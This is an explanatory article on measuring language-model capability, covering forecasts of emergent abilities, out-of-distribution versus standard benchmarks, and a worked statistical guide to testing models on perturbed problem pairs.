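$$\text{performance} = A\max(E - L,\,0) + B.$$

With $D$ fine-tuning examples, the threshold is

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^a + C.$$

The other letters are constants to estimate from the data. The forecast is the value of $E$ when $D$ equals the number of examples in the prompt.

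For the main test, they fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, and the forecasts for all four tasks succeeded. To find out how far ahead the method works, they left out the stronger checkpoints until the forecasts failed.

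| Task | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 |

The GSM8K figure is generous, because one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded. A tolerance of 0.1 in loss also allows a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA 2 on APPS, a hard programming benchmark where even the model with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of the problems. They put the threshold about 0.15 units below that model's loss, which they convert to 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by a factor of nearly three. Checking the APPS forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data.

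The method works only if fine-tuning brings out the same ability that would later appear without it. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only reveals something already there, and they suspect it will help less with agents that have to combine many skills. All the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints in the main test came from one training run, so another run could give a different threshold if the timing of an ability varies as much between seeds as it did in the Pythia models.

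OpenAI's GPT-4 report is credited with forecasting performance across a thousandfold gap in computation. The smaller models had already begun to improve on the tasks being forecast, which made the problem much easier than predicting an ability before any improvement appears. OpenAI did not publish its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

### Using existing models and benchmarks

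Both of these methods require training or fine-tuning a set of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this by using 77 public base models from 21 families. Some families perform better than others with the same amount of training computation, so plotting all the models against computation would mix differences between families with the effect of scale. The paper therefore replaces computation with a measure of general capability, calculated from scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

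Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Principal component analysis, a method for summarising many related measurements with a few numbers, showed that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in the scores. The first number, roughly an average over all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% alone. If $S$ is this short list of numbers, $C$ is training computation and $e$ is the error rate on a harder task, the method assumes

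$$\operatorname{logit}(e) \approx \beta \cdot S + b, \qquad S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f.$$

The first relation is the same for all models, but the second has separate constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ for each family $f$, because some families reach higher capability with the same amount of computation.

Ruan and colleagues report that they accurately predicted several supposedly emergent abilities using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B, and that performance rose along smooth S-shaped curves. They also report predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They tested the forecasts on stronger models left out of the fit, and published the fitted curves in advance so that they could also be checked against later models.

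Contamination can inflate the method's measure of a model's capability, and saturated benchmarks can't separate the strongest models. The method also needs models that have at least begun to succeed at the harder task, because scores of zero show no trend to extrapolate. To predict a future model's result, it needs either that model's own benchmark scores or its planned computation, and the latter works only if the model's family keeps to its earlier trend.

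Berti and colleagues describe another shortcut, which is to find simpler proxy tasks on which small models' results correlate with the ability that appears later. Its developers found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

### Tasks without a smooth trend

All these methods assume that performance follows some regular curve. When *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks, its test was how closely performance $y$ followed a simple function of the loss $x$ on held-out text:

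$$y = a\exp(cx) + b.$$

An S-shaped rise counts as a failure by this test, although Ruan and colleagues' method might be able to predict it.

Seemingly unimportant details could change the trend. The paper compared results on ten tasks used in two earlier studies, and the trends differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction as models improved in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. One difference was that the first study used fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

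The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than those trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4 text. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

The 39% success rate describes one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't an estimate of how often forecasts succeed in general. Chance may also explain some of the irregular trends. A study with one run per model size can show a decline or a jump just because the runs at neighbouring sizes fell into different clusters by chance, as in the addition experiment.

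### Noise in long extrapolations

Even pretraining loss, the most regular quantity in this field, is hard to extrapolate from very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced much of the difficulty to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how far each step moves the parameters. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they couldn't see the law at all. It became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

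Small models need such a wide search because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would find at least one such combination 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. A researcher who tries only a few settings will underestimate how well the smallest models can perform, by an amount that varies with model size.

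Long forecasts can be unreliable even when the models are well tuned. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit several times, each time with a separate set of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart further out, because they gave very different estimates of the loss that remains at any scale. A very large model's loss approaches that remaining loss, so a long forecast depends mainly on this estimate, which is the one small models determine least well.

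Lourie and colleagues propose using small experiments to choose between designs instead of predicting particular abilities. If two designs train on the same data and one reaches every level of loss with less computation, it should also need less computation to reach the matching abilities, even if nobody knows in advance what those abilities are. They acknowledge that changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability, and that small experiments are then of little use for predicting how a large model will perform.

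## Whether these tests show capability better than standard benchmarks

The claim that OOD generalisation and emergence show a model's capabilities better than standard benchmark scores rests on two separate arguments. The argument for OOD tests is that shortcuts and memorised answers fail under a distribution shift while a general procedure keeps working, so a model that succeeds probably has the general procedure. The argument for emergence is that an ability found only in larger models must come from a new procedure that smaller ones lack.

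### Two senses of "better"

One test can have better construct validity or better predictive validity than another. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts performance later or elsewhere. For example, a written driving test may accurately measure whether people know the rules of the road but be a poor predictor of who will have an accident.

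In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These shares are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

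A sound exam can be a poor predictor of how a model performs on other problems. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers. OOD tests are benchmarks too, so their designers also have to show that scores predict performance beyond the test's own problems.

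### What a pass under a shift shows

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a general procedure or to rely on a shortcut. If a model with the procedure passes a test with probability $p_G$ and one with the shortcut passes with probability $p_S$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model that passed has the procedure:

$$P(\text{procedure} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p_G}{p_G + p_S}.$$

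The following figures are invented.

| Test | $p_G$ | $p_S$ | Chance of a procedure after a pass | Chance of a procedure after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| OOD test | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| OOD test in a format that halves the pass rate | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| OOD test that overlaps with the training data | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |

The standard test can't be used here to distinguish a model that uses the shortcut from one that uses the procedure, because both pass it equally often. The OOD test is informative only because their pass rates on it differ, which the argument's premises are supposed to guarantee.

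A shortcut fails only if the shift changes the feature it relies on. A network that tells stars from moons by their position would still pass if the testers changed only the colours. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that models' sensitivity to changes in wording correlates with the level of contamination. This is some evidence that memorised answers are fragile, although the correlation could have other causes. The premise about general procedures also has exceptions, since a solver with a sound method can still make a mistake during a long calculation.

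When models do worse on an unfamiliar task than on standard benchmarks, it may be unclear which test is the poorer measure of capability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models did worse on tasks in constructed languages than their benchmark scores would suggest. The paper finds it more plausible that some of the benchmarks lack construct validity than that its own tasks measure something unrelated. It argues that much of what people call reasoning requires abstracting from meaning. But the paper's interpretation depends on the constructed-language tasks being valid, which the gap between the two scores can't establish.

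### Models that tie on the standard test

The strongest support for OOD tests comes from models that score about the same on a standard test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The process then returns one of them arbitrarily, and these models may behave very differently on shifted data.

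To test for this, the researchers trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, with different seeds and starting values. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
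| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Sampling error is only about 0.2 points on a test of 50,000 images, which is too small to explain this. The copies varied much less on images with altered brightness and on ObjectNet, so the effect of the seed depends heavily on the type of shift.

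Language models showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out MNLI examples. Their scores on most of the shifted tests varied far more, and MNLI scores poorly predicted which model would do best. On HANS, where simple rules of thumb fail, the rank correlation with the MNLI score was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The highest correlation, 0.43, was on a test with spelling errors.

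One of their medical examples is closer to real use. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random values used to start fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models were about equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar camera types, meaning their predicted probabilities matched actual disease rates about equally well, but their calibration differed clearly on the new type. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but a clinic could easily own a camera the developers never used.

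In all these cases, a developer couldn't have chosen between the models using the standard score alone, but could have done so using a shifted test. OOD tests can therefore detect differences that standard tests miss. However, the better models might only have learned a shortcut that still works under that particular shift, rather than a general procedure. The models are also small and old by current standards, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial language model with 50 seeds to see how much it varies.

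### Whether OOD scores add much to ID scores

OOD accuracy often follows ID accuracy closely, in a linear relation, across models that differ widely in ID accuracy, so a separate OOD test may add little when comparing them. The relation largely disappeared among the copies in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, whose ID accuracies differed by a fraction of a point. Both findings can be true, just as height predicts weight well across children of all ages but poorly among ten-year-olds of nearly the same height.

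A similar question arises about benchmarks in general, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, as Ruan and colleagues found. Psychologists found this pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and summarised it with a single general factor. In principal component analysis, the equivalent is the first component, roughly an average of all the scores. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, it captures a share

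$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}.$$

For five benchmarks, the share is 20% if the scores are unrelated and 90% if every correlation is 0.875.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a general factor accounts for 90% of the variance in scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. In people, it typically accounts for 40–60%. Studies of more models found lower figures than Krakauer's. Krakauer cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% across 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The studies use different statistical methods, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but all of them find a dominant factor.

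That factor partly reflects which models the researchers compared. Krakauer's sample runs from Llama 2 70B Chat to o1-preview, and newer models are better at nearly everything, which raises every correlation. Differences in model size also raise the correlations. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 language tasks and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell to 0.48 when he controlled for the number of parameters. He did not control for the amount of training data, which probably explains some of the remaining correlation.

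The general factor may have weakened in recent models. Krakauer found that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. But only four models in the later group had complete scores, too few to confirm a change.

Almost any reasonable test will put models from different generations in a similar order, so an OOD test adds little to the ranking. It adds more when the models have similar scores on the standard test, which is usually when a buyer has to choose. It also shows how far scores fall on shifted data, which a ranking omits. The best model on both tests might score 95% on the standard one and 60% on the OOD one, a drop that matters to anyone who will use the model on shifted data.

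The general factor also makes it harder to claim that a benchmark measures a particular ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled "reasoning" mostly ranked models no differently from those labelled "knowledge". The researchers then predicted models' answers to individual questions, using either one ability score shared by two benchmarks or a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Separate scores raised AUC by an average of 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

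Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of overall ability, which might hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge. Variant tests partly avoid this problem by comparing the same model's results on original and altered problems. If the model solves the originals but fails the altered versions, low overall ability alone does not explain the failure, although the alterations may have made the problems harder.

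### Whether one shift represents others

A model that does well under one shift may not do well under another. Boglioni and colleagues' partial correlations could not show whether this is true of finished models, but D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models provide some evidence. Scores on two versions of the same test, such as spelling errors in familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, correlated at 0.8. HANS scores, however, correlated at no more than 0.2 with scores on any of the other tests.

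The OOD accuracies that Boglioni and colleagues report lead to the same conclusion. Every model did badly on at least one test set, but no set was too hard for all of them.

Passing an OOD test with misspelled text shows that a model can handle misspelled text, but not that it can handle other shifts. This limit is no reason to prefer a standard test, which covers no shift. The evidence that a model has learned a general procedure gets stronger with each further shift it handles, provided the shifts would break different shortcuts. Passing tests on ten kinds of spelling error is therefore much weaker evidence than passing one spelling test, one test on a new subject and one test with longer problems.

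### Failures with other causes

A model may have the right procedure but fail because of the prompt, the harness or a refusal. A test's format can also matter as much as its subject. Desai and colleagues compared how pairs of benchmarks from a subset of their collection ranked models. Sharing an answer and scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. For example, the rankings from a multiple-choice test of refusal were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with free-form answers.

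Desai and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier evaluation project. On ten benchmarks the average rank correlation was 0.74, but on four that required a free-form answer to match a label exactly it was only 0.25. They think this is probably because HELM put worked examples in the prompt and they did not. The comparison is rough, though, because only three models appeared in both projects, and a rank correlation across three models with no ties can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

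A wrong answer can also reflect a weakness that the test was not designed to measure. In an example from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model is told only that a man and a woman both go to the gym, and then has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks.

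These problems weaken the evidence from failures more than from successes. In the invented example, a difficult format halves the pass rate whether or not the model has the procedure. A pass still raises the probability that the model has the procedure to 80%, but a failure now lowers it only to 40% instead of 20%. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the ability to follow the format separately. If a model handles the format with easy content and still fails the shifted problems, the format is much less likely to be the reason.

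### Passes with other causes

A pass is less informative when test problems assumed to be new overlap with the training data. In the last row of the invented example, overlap lets a model without the procedure pass 60% of the time, so a pass raises the probability that a model has the procedure only from 50% to 57%. A tester who mistakenly calls a test OOD may trust the result more than an ordinary benchmark score without having better evidence.

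Publishing an OOD test makes overlap with training data more likely, as the history of ARC-AGI shows. Methods can also gradually become specialised to a test without developers training on similar problems. Bean and colleagues note that once a benchmark is popular, researchers keep the methods that raise its score and drop the others. This resembles repeated use of a hidden test set, except that the whole field takes part.

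Using private or newly generated problems and new kinds of shift slows this process but doesn't stop it. An old, heavily used OOD test may therefore be worse evidence of capability than a new standard test whose questions no developer has seen.

### What emergence adds

A more basic problem with the argument from emergence is that emergence describes how scores change across a series of models, not how capable any one of them is. Suppose the three models in one family, in order of size, score 5%, 10% and 80% on a set of sums, and those in another family score 40%, 60% and 80%. Only the first family has a jump, but the largest models are equally accurate. If the first family's developer then trained two models between the second and third in size, and they scored 30% and 55%, the jump would disappear without any change to the largest model.

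Smaller models provide some evidence about how a large model succeeds. If they were trained on the same data and still do no better than guessing, the large model can't be relying on a cue simple enough for them to learn. But it might be relying on a subtler cue or on memory, since larger models can store more. An ability may be called "emergent" because it is new, improves sharply, wasn't predicted or wasn't trained for, but none of these implies that the model has learned a general procedure.

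A steep curve on one test also does not show how a model will perform under shift. BiT had far more parameters and training data than ResNet-50, and its average accuracy on pixelated images was 36 points higher. Yet its copies varied under shift, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies did. Greater scale went with better average OOD performance in this comparison but did not determine how a particular copy would behave.

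To find out whether an emergent ability reflects capability, researchers would have to test it on OOD variants of the task at every model size. The two outcomes below are hypothetical.

| Model | Original problems | Variants, if the model learned a procedure | Variants, if it memorised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Medium | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Large | 80% | 72% | 12% |

Scores on the original test show the same jump whether or not the model has learned a procedure, so only the OOD variants can provide evidence that it has. Results from smaller models show the size at which the ability appeared. Each size would also need several training runs with different random seeds, because OOD scores can differ so much between runs.

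### Evidence from real use

All this concerns construct validity. There is little direct evidence on predictive validity, meaning whether OOD scores or standard scores better predict how models perform in real use.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It discusses a contest in which 149 teams built AI agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and on a hidden evaluation. For planning, the two rankings of 20 teams correlated at 0.69, although the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation. For carrying out tasks, the correlation among 13 teams was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.45.

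The planning result suggests that a public ranking is a useful but imperfect guide to a hidden one. The other result is so uncertain that it shows only that the correlation was not high. The hidden evaluation was itself a test rather than work in a real plant, and nobody compared the public ranking with one from an OOD test. Patel and colleagues propose rating agents by their average score minus penalties for rankings that are unstable under shifts and for uneven performance across tasks. They have not yet chosen the weights or tested whether this rating predicts anything better, and they say the existing evidence is too thin to confirm their position.

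Other studies compare standard benchmarks with measures somewhat closer to real use. *TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark for productivity assistants, ranked models much as two difficult exam-style benchmarks did, with correlations above 0.9. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers, was 0.74. These preferences are closer to real use than exam questions are, but people can prefer wrong answers.

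*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) suggests three reasons why models with high benchmark scores might still disappoint in industry: contamination, unmeasured variation between answers, and rare but catastrophic errors. An OOD test might reveal the effects of contamination, but not necessarily the other two, because average accuracy doesn't show variation or severe errors, whether it is measured under a shift or on a standard test.

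A direct comparison would score the same models on both kinds of test and then record how well they did the work the tests are meant to predict. It would need many models, because with only 20, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.87, and researchers would struggle to tell a good predictor from a slightly better one.

Whether an out-of-distribution (OOD) test shows capability better than a standard benchmark also depends on the model's intended use. "Out of distribution" describes how far a test is from the training data, but a forecast depends on how close the test is to that use. A clinic choosing a model to detect eye disease should test it on images from its own camera. If the developers never used that camera, this is an OOD test, but its value comes from matching the clinic's patients and equipment. Heavily pixelated images might be further from the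 training data and still be of little help in predicting how the model would do at the clinic.

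## How to test a model, step by step

Suppose a developer claims that its model can solve arithmetic word problems, and a small team wants to check. The team can send the model questions but can't see its training data. The team can pay for a few thousand answers and recruit some people to solve problems.

### The claim, the reference and the shifts

The team should define what it is measuring before it runs any tests, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises. For example, "solves arithmetic word problems" is too vague to test, but "solves English word problems that take two to eight steps of whole-number arithmetic" is specific enough for anyone to decide whether a given problem counts.

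The team then chooses a reference distribution. It hasn't seen the training data, so it uses a collection of ordinary problems whose source it can describe. Any altered problems are OOD relative to that collection, but the team can't say whether they are OOD relative to the training data.

The claim determines which shifts to test. A model that can solve these problems should still solve them with a new story, an irrelevant sentence or ordinary typing errors, but failing at base-9 arithmetic would not contradict the claim. Each shift should also make a different shortcut fail. A new story exposes a model that has memorised particular problems, and an irrelevant sentence exposes one that uses every number in the text.

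The team should write down its list of shifts in advance and report every result. If it tests five shifts that have no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction limits that chance to 5%. It compares the smallest of the five p-values with 1%, the next with 1.25%, and so on, and stops at the first that is not below its threshold.

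### Building and checking the pairs

Each original problem needs a variant that differs from it only in the intended way. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, did this for 4,200 French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard slips. They did not change numbers or other essential words, and they excluded some edits that would produce a different real word. Without its accent, for example, "où" ("where") becomes "ou" ("or"). Two language models screened all the questions, and people reviewed the 26 that one model had marked as failing or had not assessed properly, plus a random 210. The researchers replaced four questions. A team with only 200 pairs can have people check them all.

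Unintended differences between the original problems and their variants are easy to miss. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open-weight models on the template problems of Mirzadeh and colleagues. Eight models' accuracy differed significantly between the originals and the variants. But the variants contained larger numbers, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight. A team that generates new numbers should make them similar in size to the original ones.

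Two people check the answer key by solving each variant without seeing the official answer, and the team investigates every disagreement. To measure difficulty, a larger group solves both originals and variants, but nobody gets both versions of the same problem, because they might remember the answer. The team can also check whether people agree with one another less often on the variants, which would suggest that the change made some questions ambiguous. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) makes this comparison for people and for language models.

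The team also needs controls for other causes of failure:

- **Reading.** In a separate run, the model restates each altered problem in plain form. If it can't, a wrong answer may reflect trouble with the text and not with the arithmetic.
- **Answer format.** The model answers very easy questions in the required format. When Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B returned many empty answers.
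- **Familiarity.** The model solves new, unaltered problems of the same kind. A lower score on these than on the originals suggests contamination.
- **Random variation.** The model answers the originals a second time, which shows how often its answers change when the question doesn't.

### Running the test

The team should use the same prompt, tools, reasoning effort and output limit for both versions. It can adjust these settings beforehand, but not on the problems whose results it will report, since it might then choose settings that happen to suit those problems. The network's guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for tuning. With 200 pairs, that would leave only 40 to 60 for the final test, too few to measure a moderate drop, so a small team would do better to write a few dozen extra pairs for tuning.

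A pilot run should include both originals and variants, because the model may need to write more working to solve the variants. If it often reaches the output limit, the team should raise the limit for both. The team should also investigate a pilot score far below the developer's published figure, which may mean the set-up is faulty. For example, companies that host a model sometimes run a compressed version of it.

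Most models give different answers when asked the same question again. Part of the uncertainty in a score therefore comes from the choice of questions and part from the randomness of the answers. If $x$ is a model's chance of answering a question correctly, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer's score on that question, and the model answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

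$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}.$$

Repeated answers reduce only the second term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example where the chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. In another example, with two models and 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to under 8.

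The team should average the repeated answers to each question before calculating anything else, because five answers to each of 200 questions are not 1,000 independent results. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, is not a good substitute for repetition because it may change what the team is measuring. For example, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right.

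### A worked case

Suppose the team adds an irrelevant sentence to each of 200 unrelated problems and collects one answer per version.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. To find the margin of error, the team subtracts the variant's score from the original's for each pair. This difference, $d_i$, is 1 for the 30 problems the model lost, −1 for the 10 it gained and 0 for the other 160. The average, $\bar d$, is 0.10, and its standard error is

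$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2} = 0.031.$$

The 95% interval for the drop extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from about 4 to 16 points. If the team had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems, the interval would have been 2 to 18. Pairing narrows it because a problem that is easy in one version is usually easy in the other.

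McNemar's test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the change had no effect. With $b$ problems lost and $c$ gained, it uses

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{19^2}{40} \approx 9.0,$$

which would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. The other 160 pairs do not enter the formula because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference. The test works with single right-or-wrong answers. If the team has averaged several answers per problem, it should use the paired standard error instead.

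The team cannot attribute all 30 lost problems to the extra sentence. If the model loses 12 problems and gains 12 when it answers the originals again, many of the 30 losses may be ordinary variation, although the net loss of 20 is unlikely to be. The team also should not limit the variants to problems that the model solved the first time, because some of those successes were lucky and the score would fall even if the problems were unchanged.

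#### Comparing the drop with people's

Now suppose people score 94% on the originals and 90% on the variants. Their 4-point drop leaves 6 of the model's 10 points unexplained by difficulty. The interval for those 6 points would run from about 0 to 12 if the human figures were exact. If one person answered each version of each problem, though, the human drop has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the interval widens to between −2 and 14. The test shows that the extra sentence lowered the model's accuracy, but not that it lowered it more than people's.

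How many pairs would settle the question? *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for comparing two models that also works here. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance per pair. In this case $v$ is about 0.34, from the model and the people combined, and a difference of 6 points would need about 730 pairs. Collecting more human answers per problem would lower that number.

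Subtracting the human drop also assumes that extra difficulty lowers everyone's score by the same number of points. People's error rate rose from 6% to 10%, and the model's rose from 15% to 25%. Both increased by two-thirds, so by that measure the variants affected the model no more than they affected people. The team should report both comparisons, because the data don't show which is right.

#### Refusals

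Suppose the team reads the transcripts of the 30 lost problems and finds that the model refused to answer eight of the variants. Leaving out those eight pairs reduces the drop from 10 points to about 6. The team should report both figures, but the smaller one is only approximate because the refused problems may differ from the rest. It should treat answers cut off by the output limit the same way.

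### Variants that share a template

The calculation above assumes that the 200 problems are unrelated. Suppose they came from 40 templates, with five pairs each, so that one confusing template can spoil five pairs. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each template $c$ before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

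In the most extreme case, the 30 lost problems are all the pairs from six templates, and the 10 gained are all the pairs from two others. The standard error then rises from 3.1 to 6.9 points, and the interval for the same 10-point drop runs from −4 to 24 points. Real problems are rarely this closely related, but the effect can still be large. On three established tests, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that clustering multiplied the standard error of a model's score by 1.1 to 3.

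Długosz and colleagues' retest of GSM-Symbolic allowed for clustering by repeatedly resampling whole templates. They found significant results for eight of 20 models, but didn't adjust for testing that many models, and chance would produce about one such result. The other 12 models may still have been affected, because each template had 50 variants but only one original, which left the score on the originals imprecise. A team with a fixed budget usually gains more from adding templates than from adding variants of existing ones.

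These intervals are also less reliable with small samples, because they rely on an approximation that works best with many independent results. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals designed to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. For a single score, the paper recommends the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every sample size tested. Another option is a mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty along with the language model's overall accuracy. NIST, the US standards institute, applied this method to 22 language models and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

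### Changing the problems by degrees

A single drop in accuracy shows the effect of only one size of change, so a graded test makes the same kind of change at several strengths and plots accuracy against strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, published in August 2026, did this with the 100 school maths problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model generated altered versions in seven categories, at five levels each. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the 5,673 candidates. For most categories, the level depended on how much of the text had changed, not on how much change the generator was asked to make.

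The study defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy is below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. The table gives the collapse points for the six categories that leave the right answer unchanged.

| Type of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Misspellings and other noise | None | None | None | Level 2 |
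| Layout | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Extra background | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |

GPT-4o mini scored higher than Phi-4 mini on unaltered problems (89% against 72%), but added text disrupted it more easily. A single average over all the changes would have hidden this. However, comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between categories for one model, because GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 mini wrote out their working while the other two models gave only an answer.

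The study's combined curve is misleading because it includes the seventh category, which contains questions that have no answer. That category's five levels are different kinds of unanswerable question, not increasing amounts of one change. Its level 5 questions have an impossible premise, and three of the four models recognised only 7–8% of them. The category accounts for much of o4-mini's fall on the combined curve, from 98% on unaltered problems to 65% at level 5. A team should plot each category separately and keep unanswerable questions off the curve.

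The collapse points also need error bars, which the study doesn't give. The tests with irrelevant sentences averaged about 120 per level. If GPT-4o mini's true accuracy at some level were 75%, its measured accuracy would still fall below its 71% threshold by chance nearly one time in five.

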